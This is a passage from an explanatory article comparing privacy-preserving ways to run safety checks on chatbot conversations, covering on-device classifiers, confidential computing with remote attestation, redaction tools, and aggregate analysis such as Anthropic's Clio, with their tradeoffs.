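| Technique | What enters | What is stored | Who can read it | What leaves | Can it help one person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the user's device | Messages, and possibly the whole history | Nothing, or a score on the device | Anyone who can unlock the device | Nothing, unless the designer adds an alert | Yes, with a banner |
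| Confidential computing | Encrypted chats, which software opens in a sealed part of a processor | Nothing, or encrypted data | Nobody at the company, if it works | Whatever the software allows | Yes |
| Redaction | The full text, and then a version without names and similar details | The redacted text | Reviewers or researchers | The redacted text | Only if the company keeps a link to the account |
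| Aggregate analysis | Conversations from many users | Summaries and groups | Analysts, who see the groups | Descriptions of the groups | Not directly |

A classifier on the user's phone can process months of chats without sending them anywhere new, so giving it more context reduces privacy very little. Apple's Communication Safety works this way with images. It checks a child's phone for nude pictures and blurs them, and Apple doesn't learn that it found any. A chatbot app could similarly connect an old remark about anorexia with a new question about fasting and show a banner.

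If the chatbot runs on the company's servers, the company still receives the chat, so running the safety check on the user's phone only avoids creating an additional record. A check on a phone also has to use a small model, and small classifiers such as Llama Guard have made little use of user profiles. The check does little to protect other people from a user who means harm, because that user controls the phone.

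Running the check on the phone doesn't guarantee privacy either. In 2021 Apple planned to have iPhones compare photos with fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading the photos to its cloud. The results would have gone to Apple, and staff would have reviewed accounts with enough matches. Critics warned that governments could demand searches for other images, and Apple dropped the plan the following year.

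Confidential computing lets a company run a large monitor on its own servers without being able to see the chats it processes. The processor encrypts part of its memory and blocks access to it by the company's administrators and everything else on the machine. Before the user's device sends a chat, the processor provides a signed fingerprint of the software running in that memory, a procedure called remote attestation. The device sends the chat only if the fingerprint matches a published version. Apple uses this approach for some of its AI features and publishes the server software so that outsiders can inspect it.

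The monitor can be the same model as before, so it shouldn't lose accuracy. Attestation is also the most promising answer to Gogia's worry about verification, because it lets an outsider check which software handles the text. But it proves only that the published software is running. That software might still send its operator a detailed report on every user, so someone has to read the code at the start and after each update.

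In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on such infrastructure, argues that these tools can support strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali lists software updates, trust boundaries, incidents and appeals among the open challenges. Appeals may be the hardest for users, because if nobody else can open the chat, a novelist would have to hand it over for anyone to confirm that they were writing a novel.

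### Removing names and looking only at groups

Redaction means removing identifying details from a text before someone else sees it. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small redaction model that developers can download. A hospital could therefore run it on its own computers and send out only the redacted text.

A redacted text can still identify someone, because models can often infer facts such as the user's country from what remains.

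Redaction can also remove information the monitor needs. "I'm going to Anna's on Friday and she won't see Saturday" is much less useful without the name and the days, because a reviewer has to know whether there is an identifiable victim and how soon the attack might come. Consistent placeholders such as "Person 1" would preserve who did what to whom, but a placeholder for "Friday" would hide how soon that is.

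Redaction is therefore poorly suited to emergencies, but it works well for tasks where the person's identity doesn't matter, such as training reviewers or checking a sample of a monitor's mistakes.

Anthropic's Clio reports on groups of conversations rather than individuals. As Alex Tamkin and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024), a model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio discards groups that are too small and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might see "questions about extended fasting" and how common they are, but no transcripts.

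The researchers tested Clio on invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. That is very good for measuring trends, but it doesn't show how well Clio would find one person in danger, which Clio isn't meant to do. The minimum group size protects privacy by hiding rare cases. If ten of a million chats contain a real threat, they may never form a group large enough to appear.

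Clio can find organised misuse because such misuse leaves behind many similar conversations. Anthropic used it to discover and remove a network of accounts that were producing spam, even though no single conversation broke the rules. To remove the accounts, Anthropic must have had some way to trace the group of conversations back to them. Users may therefore not be anonymous to the company, even though they are to an analyst who reads the descriptions.

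Aggregate analysis can also make the other monitors less intrusive. Using Clio, Anthropic found that its classifiers were wrongly flagging harmless conversations, including some by *Dungeons & Dragons* players asking about combat. Fixing such an error keeps a whole group of users' chats from being flagged, without the analyst needing to know who they are.
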